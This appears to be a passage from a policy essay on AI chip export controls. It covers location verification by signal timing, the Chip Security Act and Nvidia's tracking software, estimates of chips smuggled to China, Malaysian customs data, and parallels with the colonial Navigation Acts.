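1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
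2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the result.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which identifies the chip that replied.
4. The landmark multiplies the round-trip time by the speed of the signal, then halves the result because the signal travelled both ways.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a buyer declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark in that city gets a reply from it after 10 milliseconds. A signal could have covered 2,000 km in that time, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away. It is not in Hong Kong, which is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. It could still be in Singapore, about 300 km away, or in much of Sumatra.

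The table applies the same calculation to other reply times at the Kuala Lumpur landmark.

| Round trip | Greatest possible distance | What the reply excludes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | Singapore, Hong Kong and the rest of China |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | Hong Kong and the rest of China |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | Hong Kong, but not the Chinese island of Hainan |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | None of these places |

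The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables take indirect routes, and network equipment and the chip's own calculations add delay. A slow reply therefore proves little about the chip's location. A chip in the same city as the landmark might take 30 milliseconds to answer over a congested network, and telling it apart from one in Hong Kong would require repeating the test or comparing results from other landmarks.

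A fast reply is much harder to fake. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that an attacker can add delay to a signal but cannot remove it, so interference can only enlarge the area in which the chip might be. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than signals in fibre, so a cautious official might assume that the 10-millisecond chip was within 1,500 km instead of 1,000, which would still exclude all of China.

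A smuggler could try to get round the timing check by extracting the secret key from a chip in Shenzhen and putting it in a computer in Malaysia, which could then answer in the chip's place. This would be far harder than moving a sticker, and he would have to repeat it for every chip. But Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that an attacker with enough resources could falsify a chip's apparent location. A broker with a rented warehouse probably would not have those resources, though a Chinese state agency might.

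Geography also limits the method. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to show that a chip was not in China. Some shipments that C4ADS traced to Hong Kong and mainland China went through Vietnam. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but often not enough to distinguish two data centres in the same city.

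Timing also cannot show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent a processor in Kuala Lumpur and use it over a network, and the chip will pass every location test because it has not moved. The test also needs a connection, so a chip that a smuggler has switched off, or taken to a data centre with no outside network, will not reply. A missing reply might mean the chip is in China, in a repair shop or in a crate, and an inspector would have to go to its declared address to find out.

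In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald describes the method in similarly limited terms, saying that an official checking a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia "can rule out that the chip is further away". That suits most export-control purposes, since BIS mainly needs to know whether the chip is in China, not its exact location.

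### What checking would cost

Some of the necessary equipment already exists. Transformer reports that researchers have demonstrated the method with H100s, which can prove their identity cryptographically. According to a former Intel firmware engineer cited in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Nvidia could probably add the feature without much work through a firmware update, a change to the low-level software that controls the chip. The article also cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide.

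The most careful assessment of chip-tracking methods is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen judged each method by whether officials could verify the result, how accurate it was, how well it resisted tampering, and whether they could repeat it. Of the methods they considered, including inspections by post and by video, inventory software and satellite positioning, only physical inspections and timed replies met all four standards.

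The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, covering many combinations of assumptions, to compare the cost of those two methods. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than the other method in any scenario, Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by CSET. But a simulation cannot show how smugglers would respond to a real system, and Feldgoise said the deterrent effect was unknowable.

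CSET concluded that location verification would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It also warned that supporters had given too little attention to the method's shortcomings. It recommended combining timed replies from chips with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. If a thousand chips in a Johor data centre stop responding, an inspector can go there first instead of choosing a site at random.

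Such a system would probably have made the scheme alleged in the Supermicro case much harder to carry out, because a dummy server with a genuine label cannot produce a chip's signature. The real chips would have had to keep replying from Southeast Asia while customers used them in China.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tool

The Chip Security Act, introduced by Republican Senator Tom Cotton in May 2025, would make some form of checking compulsory. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the bill covers items listed under 3A090 and 4A090, the entries that BIS created in 2022. As introduced, it would require such chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with them.

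Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach the Act to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to do so. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's prospects are good, but as of 4 December it was not yet law.

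The Act's effect would depend on which method companies choose. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and timed signals as possibilities in the draft. Faisal describes the version for the defence bill as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring. A company that only had to submit an inventory would be vouching for its own conduct, much as a shipowner did when he swore that no foreigner held a share in his vessel. CSET found that inventory software did not meet its standard for security.

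There are practical reasons to allow a choice of methods at first. Some data centres have no outside connection, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, says operators could use periodic on-site audits instead. CSET also recommends letting companies test different approaches before BIS decides which to require, but only those that meet CSET's four standards. A permanent choice that included weak methods would be harder to defend, because smugglers would pick the easiest to fool.

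Nvidia has objected to tracking on security grounds, with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, so an attacker who gained control of one could shut down a customer's data centre. In the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, supporters reply that the bill cannot be read to require any mechanism that hinders a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.

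That answers the objection to the bill as written, since a landmark can time a chip's reply without being able to turn the chip off. A customer could still worry about what might come next. The IAPS paper that proposed location verification also discussed a future in which regulators could remotely lock or slow down chips in restricted places, once other mechanisms made that possible. A foreign government deciding whether to rely on Nvidia could reasonably consider that possibility even if Congress has no such plan.

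In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also questioned whether tracking would work, calling the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this", Newsroom America reports. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not answer the magazine's request for comment, so Foster is the only source for the quotation.

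An Nvidia product makes his account easier to believe. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their processors across several data centres. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it uses information from the servers and the delay in their communications to check whether chips are where they should be. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Nvidia declined to say whether the software could prevent smuggling when Reuters asked.

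By November 2026, Nvidia was presenting its Fleet Intelligence software as a tool against smuggling. In a press release on 30 November, it announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are companies that specialise in renting out AI processors. The software lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery and created the post of chief compliance officer.

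The requirement is narrower than it may sound. The press release gave no starting date and did not say which chips the requirement covers or what would happen to a company that refused. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 data-centre processors, not much more than Epoch AI's estimate of what Company-1 alone bought. According to Voltgrid News, the software relies on signed self-reports that work only with Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which leaves out the older H100. Researchers have used H100s to demonstrate location verification, so this appears to be a limit of the product rather than the chip.

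Some of the burden will fall on honest buyers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) that new licence rules were already adding work for customers who had passed background checks. He worried about "vilifying an entire region" but was willing to install Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval. Honest companies may therefore welcome reliable tracking, because it gives them more convincing evidence to show officials than a promise.

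### Who makes advanced chips

Concentration is the other half of the third view, and the contrast with the colonial trade is very large. An advanced AI chip passes through several specialised companies before it reaches a server:

| Stage | Main companies |
|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia is the leading seller, and AMD, Google and Amazon also design AI chips |
| Fabrication | Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them |
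| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's supply |
| Packaging | TSMC joins many of the processors and memory stacks into a single unit |

TSMC made more than 90 per cent of the world's advanced semiconductors in 2023, according to CSIS. It depends on a few toolmakers. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on silicon, and several of the other essential machines come from American firms. To estimate how many advanced processors exist, an official can start with the production records of a handful of companies. Nobody could have estimated Virginia's tobacco crop that way, because thousands of planters grew it and many shipped it from their own riverside landings.

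The foreign direct product rule gives the United States legal power over chips that never enter the country. A foreign chip can fall under the rule if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the essential equipment in the plant that made it is such a product. Anyone who wants to send that chip, or a computer containing it, to a restricted destination such as China needs an American licence.

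If TSMC makes a processor in Taiwan and a Taiwanese company builds it into a server for a buyer in Shenzhen, the Taiwanese company needs Washington's permission to fill the order, even though the goods never crossed the American border and no American handled them. American export rules require this because TSMC used American equipment. Almost every advanced chip factory in the world uses some American machinery or design software, so the rules cover far more than the chips made in the United States.

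Parliament had nothing comparable. It could tell English colonists where to send their sugar, but it had no authority over sugar that French planters grew on Guadeloupe. It taxed French sugar in 1733, but it could collect the tax only if the sugar entered a British colony and an officer noticed it.

The American rule is also easier to enforce against TSMC than against a small trader, although BIS has the same legal claim over both companies' transactions. TSMC has a strong reason to obey because it would suffer badly if it lost access to American machines, spare parts and customers. A reseller in Hong Kong who deals in a few servers at a time has much less to lose.

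### Two precedents for concentrated trade

The eighteenth-century tea trade also began with only a few sellers, the chartered companies that brought tea from China. This helped Parliament very little, because most of them were outside its control. Britain could regulate its own East India Company in detail, but smugglers bought from the company's foreign rivals.

Washington is in a stronger position because Nvidia is an American company and TSMC relies on American equipment, but that position depends on China having no good alternative supplier. CNAS found chip information for 22 notable AI models trained entirely in China by 2025, and only two of them used Chinese chips. The Chinese chipmaker Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation already makes processors for Huawei. If it learns to make enough good ones, China could buy from it instead, as the Vernons of Newport could buy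 tea in Sweden.

American lawmakers are trying to delay this by restricting chipmaking machines as well as chips. The MATCH Act, another of the bills that Scott agreed to attach to the defence bill, would limit the sale and servicing of equipment from ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron, Faisal reports. That would extend the controls to an earlier and even more concentrated stage of production, whereas Parliament had no single machine it could withhold to slow the growth of French sugar.

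Tobacco is a more encouraging example for BIS. Wartime convoys helped end direct Dutch trade with the Chesapeake. They made smuggling harder partly because they put more of the crop in the hands of a few merchants and planters who profited from the lawful route. This suggests that the historical record can help explain the effects of concentration, so having few chip factories is not a reason to reject the comparison.

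### After the first sale

Nvidia and TSMC can control a chip only while they own it or while the buyer still needs something from them. After that, as Feldgoise told Tavenner, each sale on the way to the final user gives someone a chance to divert the chip. Chips from one fabricator can therefore end up with thousands of owners, and BIS then faces a problem closer to that of the colonial customs service.

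Chips can be diverted even at the first sale. CSIS reports allegations that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. This should have been the easiest point at which to stop the trade, because TSMC was the most important manufacturer in the industry and was making the chips itself. If the allegations are right, TSMC knew exactly what it was producing but not who the customer was, and Huawei did not need false shipping labels or a warehouse in Malaysia to get the chips.

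Nvidia now asks neoclouds for lists of their clients, and how much computing each client needs, before it allocates any chips, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, which draws on reporting by The Information. It can also take chips back if the data centre they were meant for falls behind schedule. That second condition could have exposed the problem early with a buyer like Company-1, which allegedly ordered thousands of servers without enough space to install them.

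Nvidia can make such demands because customers want more chips than it can supply. A cloud company that refuses may have to wait for chips while its competitors grow. In the 1640s, planters on St Kitts were glad to find any ship that would take their tobacco, and could hardly have asked a Dutch captain for a list of his customers. If chips became plentiful, Nvidia would have less power over its buyers and more reason to keep them happy.

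Nvidia has also reportedly told foreign cloud providers that at least 51 per cent of their revenue must come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Revenue is a crude measure of who is using the chips, because a provider that earned 49 per cent of its income from Chinese clients could still pass, although one that mainly served them would be excluded.

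These checks depend heavily on Nvidia, which earns money from the sales it is supposed to question. At the Senate hearing, Huang maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). That may be true, but a seller can comply with the law without looking very hard for reasons to refuse a sale. Supermicro's compliance staff did look, and prosecutors allege that one of the company's founders pressed them to hurry.

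CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks, to avoid a conflict of interest. A single organisation, which could be BIS, the designer or a trusted third party, would also track where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner. Fleet Intelligence is further from that model because the cloud company installs the software and presents the results when BIS conducts an audit. The landing certificates under the Navigation Acts were at least supposed to come from someone other than the shipper, although merchants learned to forge them.

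American authorities have sometimes hidden tracking devices in shipments they thought smugglers were likely to divert, without telling the buyer or the seller, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A hidden tracker doesn't depend on anyone in the supply chain being honest. But it locates the shipment only while it stays with the servers, and officials must already suspect a shipment before they put one in it.

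## How many chips get through

Nobody yet tracks most AI chips after their first sale, so researchers have to estimate how many reach China illegally. The most detailed public estimate, from Epoch AI in April 2026, gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3 per cent of the world's, or roughly what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied more of China's capacity than lawful imports and Chinese factories combined.

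These figures cover only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Historians have no comparable total for colonial tobacco or sugar.

### Counting diverted chips

Epoch AI made two separate estimates, one of chips leaving the lawful supply chain and one of chips on sale in China. The estimates should roughly agree, since nearly every smuggled chip has to go through both stages.

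For the first, Epoch AI listed the cases that prosecutors and reporters had made public in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The twelve cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 of the H100-equivalents, Megaspeed for 111,000, and the other ten cases for about 30,000. The smallest case involved a college student with six A100s.

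This total could be too high because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, or too low because investigators have not found every scheme. Epoch AI assumes the reports are about 80 per cent accurate. Its median guess is that investigators and reporters have found 25 per cent of the smuggled capacity, with a range from 10 to 80 per cent.

A simplified version of the calculation has two steps:

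1. Multiply the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents by 0.8 for accuracy, which leaves about 226,000.
2. Divide by the share detected. At 25 per cent, the answer is about 902,000.

That is well above the median of 530,000 that Epoch AI got from this method, mainly because Epoch also allows for some chips in the two largest cases not having reached China. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers got there, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing processors. Using the midpoint of each range lowers the alleged total to about 191,000 before the adjustment for accuracy. The table shows both versions, in H100-equivalents.

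| Share of smuggling detected | Two largest cases counted in full | Two largest cases at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.26 million | 1.53 million |
| 25% | 902,000 | 612,000 |
| 80% | 282,000 | 191,000 |

The right-hand column is close to Epoch AI's range for this method, 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate changes the estimate by a factor of eight.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its guess partly on its estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It expects investigators to do better with chips than with some other contraband, because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged capacity, so the estimate depends on how many schemes of that size remain hidden. If big schemes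 are hard to conceal, most of the smuggling may already be public. But one more scheme as large as Company-1's would raise the alleged total by half.

### Whether Megaspeed's chips count twice

Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice. In April, it listed Company-1 and Megaspeed as separate cases, but in the December 2026 indictment, prosecutors connect Megaspeed to Supermicro's servers through the businessman Shuwei Shao.

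This would be double counting only if some of the chips missing from Megaspeed's sites were in servers that Company-1 bought. The public allegations do not show that. The timing also suggests that the two are separate firms, since Supermicro kept dealing with Company-1 for months after blocking Megaspeed. Company-1 could still have bought some servers on Megaspeed's behalf, so an overlap is possible.

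The error would be largest if every missing Megaspeed chip had come through Company-1, in which case the alleged total would fall from 282,000 to 171,000. The midpoint estimate, which assumes that a quarter of smuggling is detected, would fall from 612,000 to about 434,000. A plausible change in the detection rate could alter the estimate by more than that.

Epoch AI may also have missed some chips in this case. If Shao obtained Supermicro servers through other stand-ins, such as the Japanese company that prosecutors mention, those servers might be missing from both figures.

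### Counting sellers in China

For its second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* had found more than 70 distributors and spoken to 25 of them, and a month later the *New York Times* had found nearly 100 shops. One dealer told the *Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

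Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. If 75 dealers averaged 2,000 chips each, they would have sold 150,000. Some companies arrange their own smuggling, so Epoch AI assumed that dealers handle about 82 per cent of the trade and scaled up its results, which would bring the total to 183,000. If those 75 dealers averaged only 500 chips each, the total would be about 46,000.

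This method produced a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Its main weakness is that dealers have reasons to exaggerate their stock, and two brokers can offer the same server.

Epoch AI combined the two models by running each many times and averaging the results, giving more weight to the count of diverted chips. Averaging narrows the range because an overestimate from one model often cancels an underestimate from the other. This works best when the errors are unrelated, but both models rely on what reporters happened to find, and five cases appear on both lists. If Epoch AI had instead drawn each result from one model or the other, its range would have been roughly 200,000 to 2 million, which seems to reflect the uncertainty more fairly.

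### Other estimates

CNAS made the first careful estimate, which covered only 2024. Its median was 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The researchers, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, modelled two routes: shell companies that bought small numbers from resellers, and real cloud companies that bought in bulk and sent some of the chips on. As a rough check, they added up the stock advertised on Chinese marketplaces, which implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They called the marketplace data patchy and probably unreliable.

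ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used the CNAS figure for 2024 and a new model for 2025. Before the Supermicro charges, the model's median estimate was 240,000 H100-equivalents. Because of that single case, the author raised the lower bound, which increased the median by 30 per cent to 312,000.

| Estimate | Period | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, using Epoch AI's conversion | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
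| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates are closer in number of chips than in computing capacity. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 280,000 chips and ChinaTalk estimates 216,000. Much of the remaining difference in capacity comes from their assumptions about which chips smugglers chose. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the 2025 chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and one Blackwell B200 has about two and a half times the capacity of an H100.

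ChinaTalk started from the CNAS number, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS, so the three findings do not independently confirm one another.

ChinaTalk also published a separate estimate of China's total computing capacity, based on what Chinese AI models would need. It came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, almost the same as the total from counting chips. Because both totals include capacity rented abroad, their agreement doesn't confirm the smuggled part. If smugglers had brought in half as many chips and Chinese companies had rented enough extra capacity to make up the difference, the total would have been the same.

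In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity. ChinaTalk's medians imply just over half.

### Chinese and Malaysian customs records

Customs records are a check that does not depend on prosecutors, reporters or dealers. When a company ships a server from Malaysia to China, Malaysian officials should record an export and Chinese officials an import. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Isabel Juniewicz, September 2026) compares the two sets of records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

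Smuggling could easily produce such a gap. Selling restricted chips is legal in China, so the importer can declare a server honestly, while the exporter has a reason to hide it. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers that someone had falsely declared as electrical components before re-exporting them to another Asian country. If a shipment like that reached China and the buyer declared it correctly, China would record a server import, but Malaysia would have no matching server export on record.

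The two countries' records can also differ for innocent reasons. For example, customs agencies often include freight and insurance in the value of imports but not of exports. *China's customs BOP gap is not a customs problem*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes this as a small markup. Even a 10 per cent markup would explain only $60 million of the $3.2 billion gap.

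Indirect shipping could explain much more. Malaysia has real server factories. According to TrendForce (2025), the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began mass production in Johor in 2023, and by the end of 2024 Supermicro had started shipping from new facilities there that could make up to 5,000 server racks a month. If a Johor factory sends a server to China through Singapore, Chinese customs may record it as an import from Malaysia, where it was made, while Malaysian customs records it as an export to Singapore. Researchers could test this by checking whether Malaysia's recorded server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong were large enough to account for the missing $3.2 billion.

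Goods in transit are another possibility. In June 2026 Malaysian officials found 72 servers with advanced chips in a free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport*. If Malaysia's export figures exclude cargo that only passes through such a zone, they could omit lawful shipments as well as smuggled ones. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips, since until April 2025 Nvidia could lawfully sell China the H20, a weaker processor it had designed to comply with the controls.

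Enough equipment entered Malaysia to supply a trade of this size. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, compared with $3.4 million in March 2023. But Malaysia was also rapidly building data centres, which needed servers too.

If the whole gap consisted of smuggled eight-chip servers at about $250,000 each, the price Company-1 appears to have paid, it would represent about 12,800 servers, or 102,000 chips. If Chinese importers declared black-market prices twice as high, there would be half as many. Either figure would be well within Epoch AI's estimate, but adding it to that estimate could count some chips twice, because Megaspeed's data centres were in Malaysia.

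The gap could also understate the smuggling, since it leaves out chips that went to the mainland through Hong Kong under another description or that the Chinese importer declared as something else. The customs records are therefore useful evidence of smuggling worth billions of dollars, but they don't establish the total. The two Malaysian seizures of 2026 were worth about $25 million, less than 2 per cent of the average yearly gap.

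### What smuggled chips cost

Black-market prices show how scarce the controls have made chips in China. Three brokered sales on Epoch AI's list, of 2,000 to 4,800 chips each, work out at about $48,000 to $52,000 per H100-equivalent. In two other cases, Epoch AI's figures imply a manufacturer's price of about $25,000 for an H100, so the brokers' customers paid roughly double that. In the largest of the three sales, though, the chips had cost about $37,500 each before resale, and the buyer paid only 28 per cent more.

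If smugglers could supply as many chips as Chinese buyers wanted, competition should push the markup down towards what is needed to cover the cost and risk of smuggling. A markup of 50 to 100 per cent suggests either that supply is still limited or that smugglers charge a lot for the risk.

Lawful supply also affects demand for smuggled chips. The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* found that Chinese distributors began selling B200s in May 2025, shortly after the United States stopped sales of the H20. The B200 became the most sought-after and most widely available chip on the black market. Demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when the United States lifted the H20 ban in July, according to Epoch AI, although China then restricted H20 imports itself.

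However, CNAS cites a *Financial Times* report from September 2024 that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. That is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage, though data-centre owners may have been renting out older chips cheaply, or building faster than they found customers. All these prices date from 2024 and 2025, so they are a poor guide to what a smuggled chip costs now.

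### Whether the controls still bind

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware controls will largely fail to slow Chinese AI. Smuggling is profitable and reportedly widespread, and Chatham House expects that "any single point of control will be circumvented". It considers it a bigger problem that developers can get more from the same chips by improving their algorithms, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it released a competitive model at a much lower price than its American rivals. Chatham House proposes also limiting access to AI models and cloud computing, so that anyone evading the controls would face several barriers.

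The smuggling estimates support the first part of this argument only up to a point. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were a third of China's capacity, smuggling increased that capacity by about half. The smuggled chips provided nearly as much computing power as China has acquired from Huawei's two main AI chips since early 2024, which ChinaTalk estimates at about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

Smuggling looks much smaller beside the American total. By Epoch AI's median estimates, it raised China's share of the world's AI computing capacity from about 6 per cent to 9 per cent. Even 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents would have raised that share to only about 13 per cent. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips China made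 itself. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips China would need to close much of the gap with the largest American cloud companies.

Chinese factories are unlikely to close the gap soon either. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* made generous assumptions about Huawei's output, including 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even so, Huawei would produce only about 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. Epoch AI also puts Huawei below 4 per cent in 2026, and thinks the figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory.

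American companies might have bought most of the world's chips even without the controls, so America's lead does not prove that the controls caused it. A better test is to compare what Chinese buyers got with what the same money could have bought without the controls. They spent almost $18 billion on H20s before the April 2025 ban, according to Epoch AI, and got about 220,000 H100-equivalents. At $25,000 each, that sum would have bought 720,000 H100s. If they also paid one and a half to two times the normal price for 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, that money could have bought about 1 million to 1.3 million at the normal price. In total, they got roughly 880,000 H100-equivalents and might otherwise have had 1.7 million to 2 million.

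By this rough calculation, the controls cut what Chinese buyers got for their money by about half, even with widespread smuggling. The effect could be smaller, because Nvidia might not have had so many H100s to sell, and the H20's large memory makes it better at running trained models than its H100-equivalent rating suggests. It could be larger, because Chinese companies might have spent far more if they could have bought the best chips openly.

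Better algorithms do not remove this disadvantage, because American developers can use them too. If a new method halves the computing needed to train a model, the company with more chips can still train more models, or larger ones. Chatham House's argument is stronger where a fixed level of ability is enough. A laboratory that needs an AI system for one particular job benefits from each improvement in efficiency, however many chips its rivals own.

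Buyers order smuggled chips 200 or 300 at a time, which leaves the chips scattered among many owners. According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how much smuggled capacity works in large clusters, since Nvidia would not repair the chips. xAI could use its chips for a few large projects, but no single Chinese developer controls all 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents.

Grunewald has argued for stronger enforcement. In a 2025 CNAS paper, he and Fist concluded that smuggling was probably large enough to undermine the controls significantly, but they blamed this partly on how little the United States spent on preventing it. They calculated that smugglers had probably made a $140 million profit on three reported deals, while BIS had about $55 million a year for export enforcement. Britain likewise spent too little on customs officers in its American colonies to learn how well the Navigation Acts could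 have worked there.

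## Whether third countries help or resist

A government that restricts trade needs fewer officers if other governments help stop the goods. The Dutch Republic had little reason to help England, since much of its income came from the trade that Parliament wanted for English merchants. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand are not America's rivals in making chips, and they have reasons both to help the United States and to ignore diversion.

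### England and the Dutch Republic

England fought the Dutch three times, in 1652–1654, 1665–1667 and 1672–1674. The Act of 1651 was one cause of the first war, along with English searches of Dutch ships and England's demand that foreigners salute its flag. Dutch envoys had tried to persuade England to withdraw the Act, but the peace of 1654 left it in force.

England partly relaxed the Navigation Acts only after a humiliating defeat. In June 1667 a Dutch fleet sailed up the River Medway, burned English warships at anchor and towed away the flagship. The following month, the two countries signed a commercial treaty at Breda that let Dutch ships bring German goods to England if those goods normally reached the sea through Dutch territory. This helped merchants in the Rhine trade but did not change the rules for French wine or Virginia tobacco. It also left customs officers with the new problem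 of judging whether a Dutch captain's cargo really came from Germany.

In treaties of 1668 and 1674, England also accepted that when the Dutch were neutral in a war, they could carry most goods to England's enemies. None of this made Dutch officials enforce the Navigation Acts. On St Eustatius, they collected a small duty on trade that broke the Acts instead of stopping it.

By the 1770s, Britain's main complaint about St Eustatius was that its merchants sold arms to the American rebels, who paid partly in tobacco and indigo that the Acts reserved for Britain. The States General, the Dutch Republic's governing assembly, banned arms exports to the rebellious colonies in 1775 at Britain's request, but merchants kept shipping them. In 1776 the island's governor, Johannes de Graeff, saluted the American flag. Britain declared war on the Republic in December 1780, when the Dutch were about to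 join Russia and other neutral states in a league to protect their shipping.

On 3 February 1781 Admiral George Rodney captured St Eustatius before anyone there had heard about the war. He confiscated all the goods on the island and deported the merchants, including British ones, treating the Jewish merchants especially harshly. A French squadron then seized much of the loot on its way to Britain, and French troops took the island that November. After the Dutch recovered it in 1784, the merchants came back. Britain had interrupted the trade for a few years by going to war, 130 years after the first Navigation Act and mainly to stop the arms shipments.

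### Permits, fraud charges and missing records

Malaysia introduced a permit rule for AI chips in July 2025, after the United States pressed it to stop the chips from reaching China. According to Baker McKenzie, a company must notify the trade ministry at least 30 days before exporting advanced AI chips or moving them through Malaysia if it knows or has reason to suspect that they may support weapons of mass destruction. The ministry can then require a permit. Applicants must supply a re-export licence from the country the chips came from, which for American chips would come from the US government.

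The condition about weapons of mass destruction could exempt most of the trade. If a Chinese internet company wants chips for a chatbot, its supplier may have nothing to report, because a chatbot is unrelated to such weapons. Baker McKenzie considered it unclear how closely Malaysia would examine such sales.

Customs officers seem to have read the rule broadly. After they seized 30 falsely declared servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport in October 2026, the airport's customs director said that sending the servers on required a permit. The false declaration alone, however, would probably have justified the seizure. According to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026), the director linked the network behind the shipment to at least five cases, together worth more than 100 million ringgit (about $25 million).

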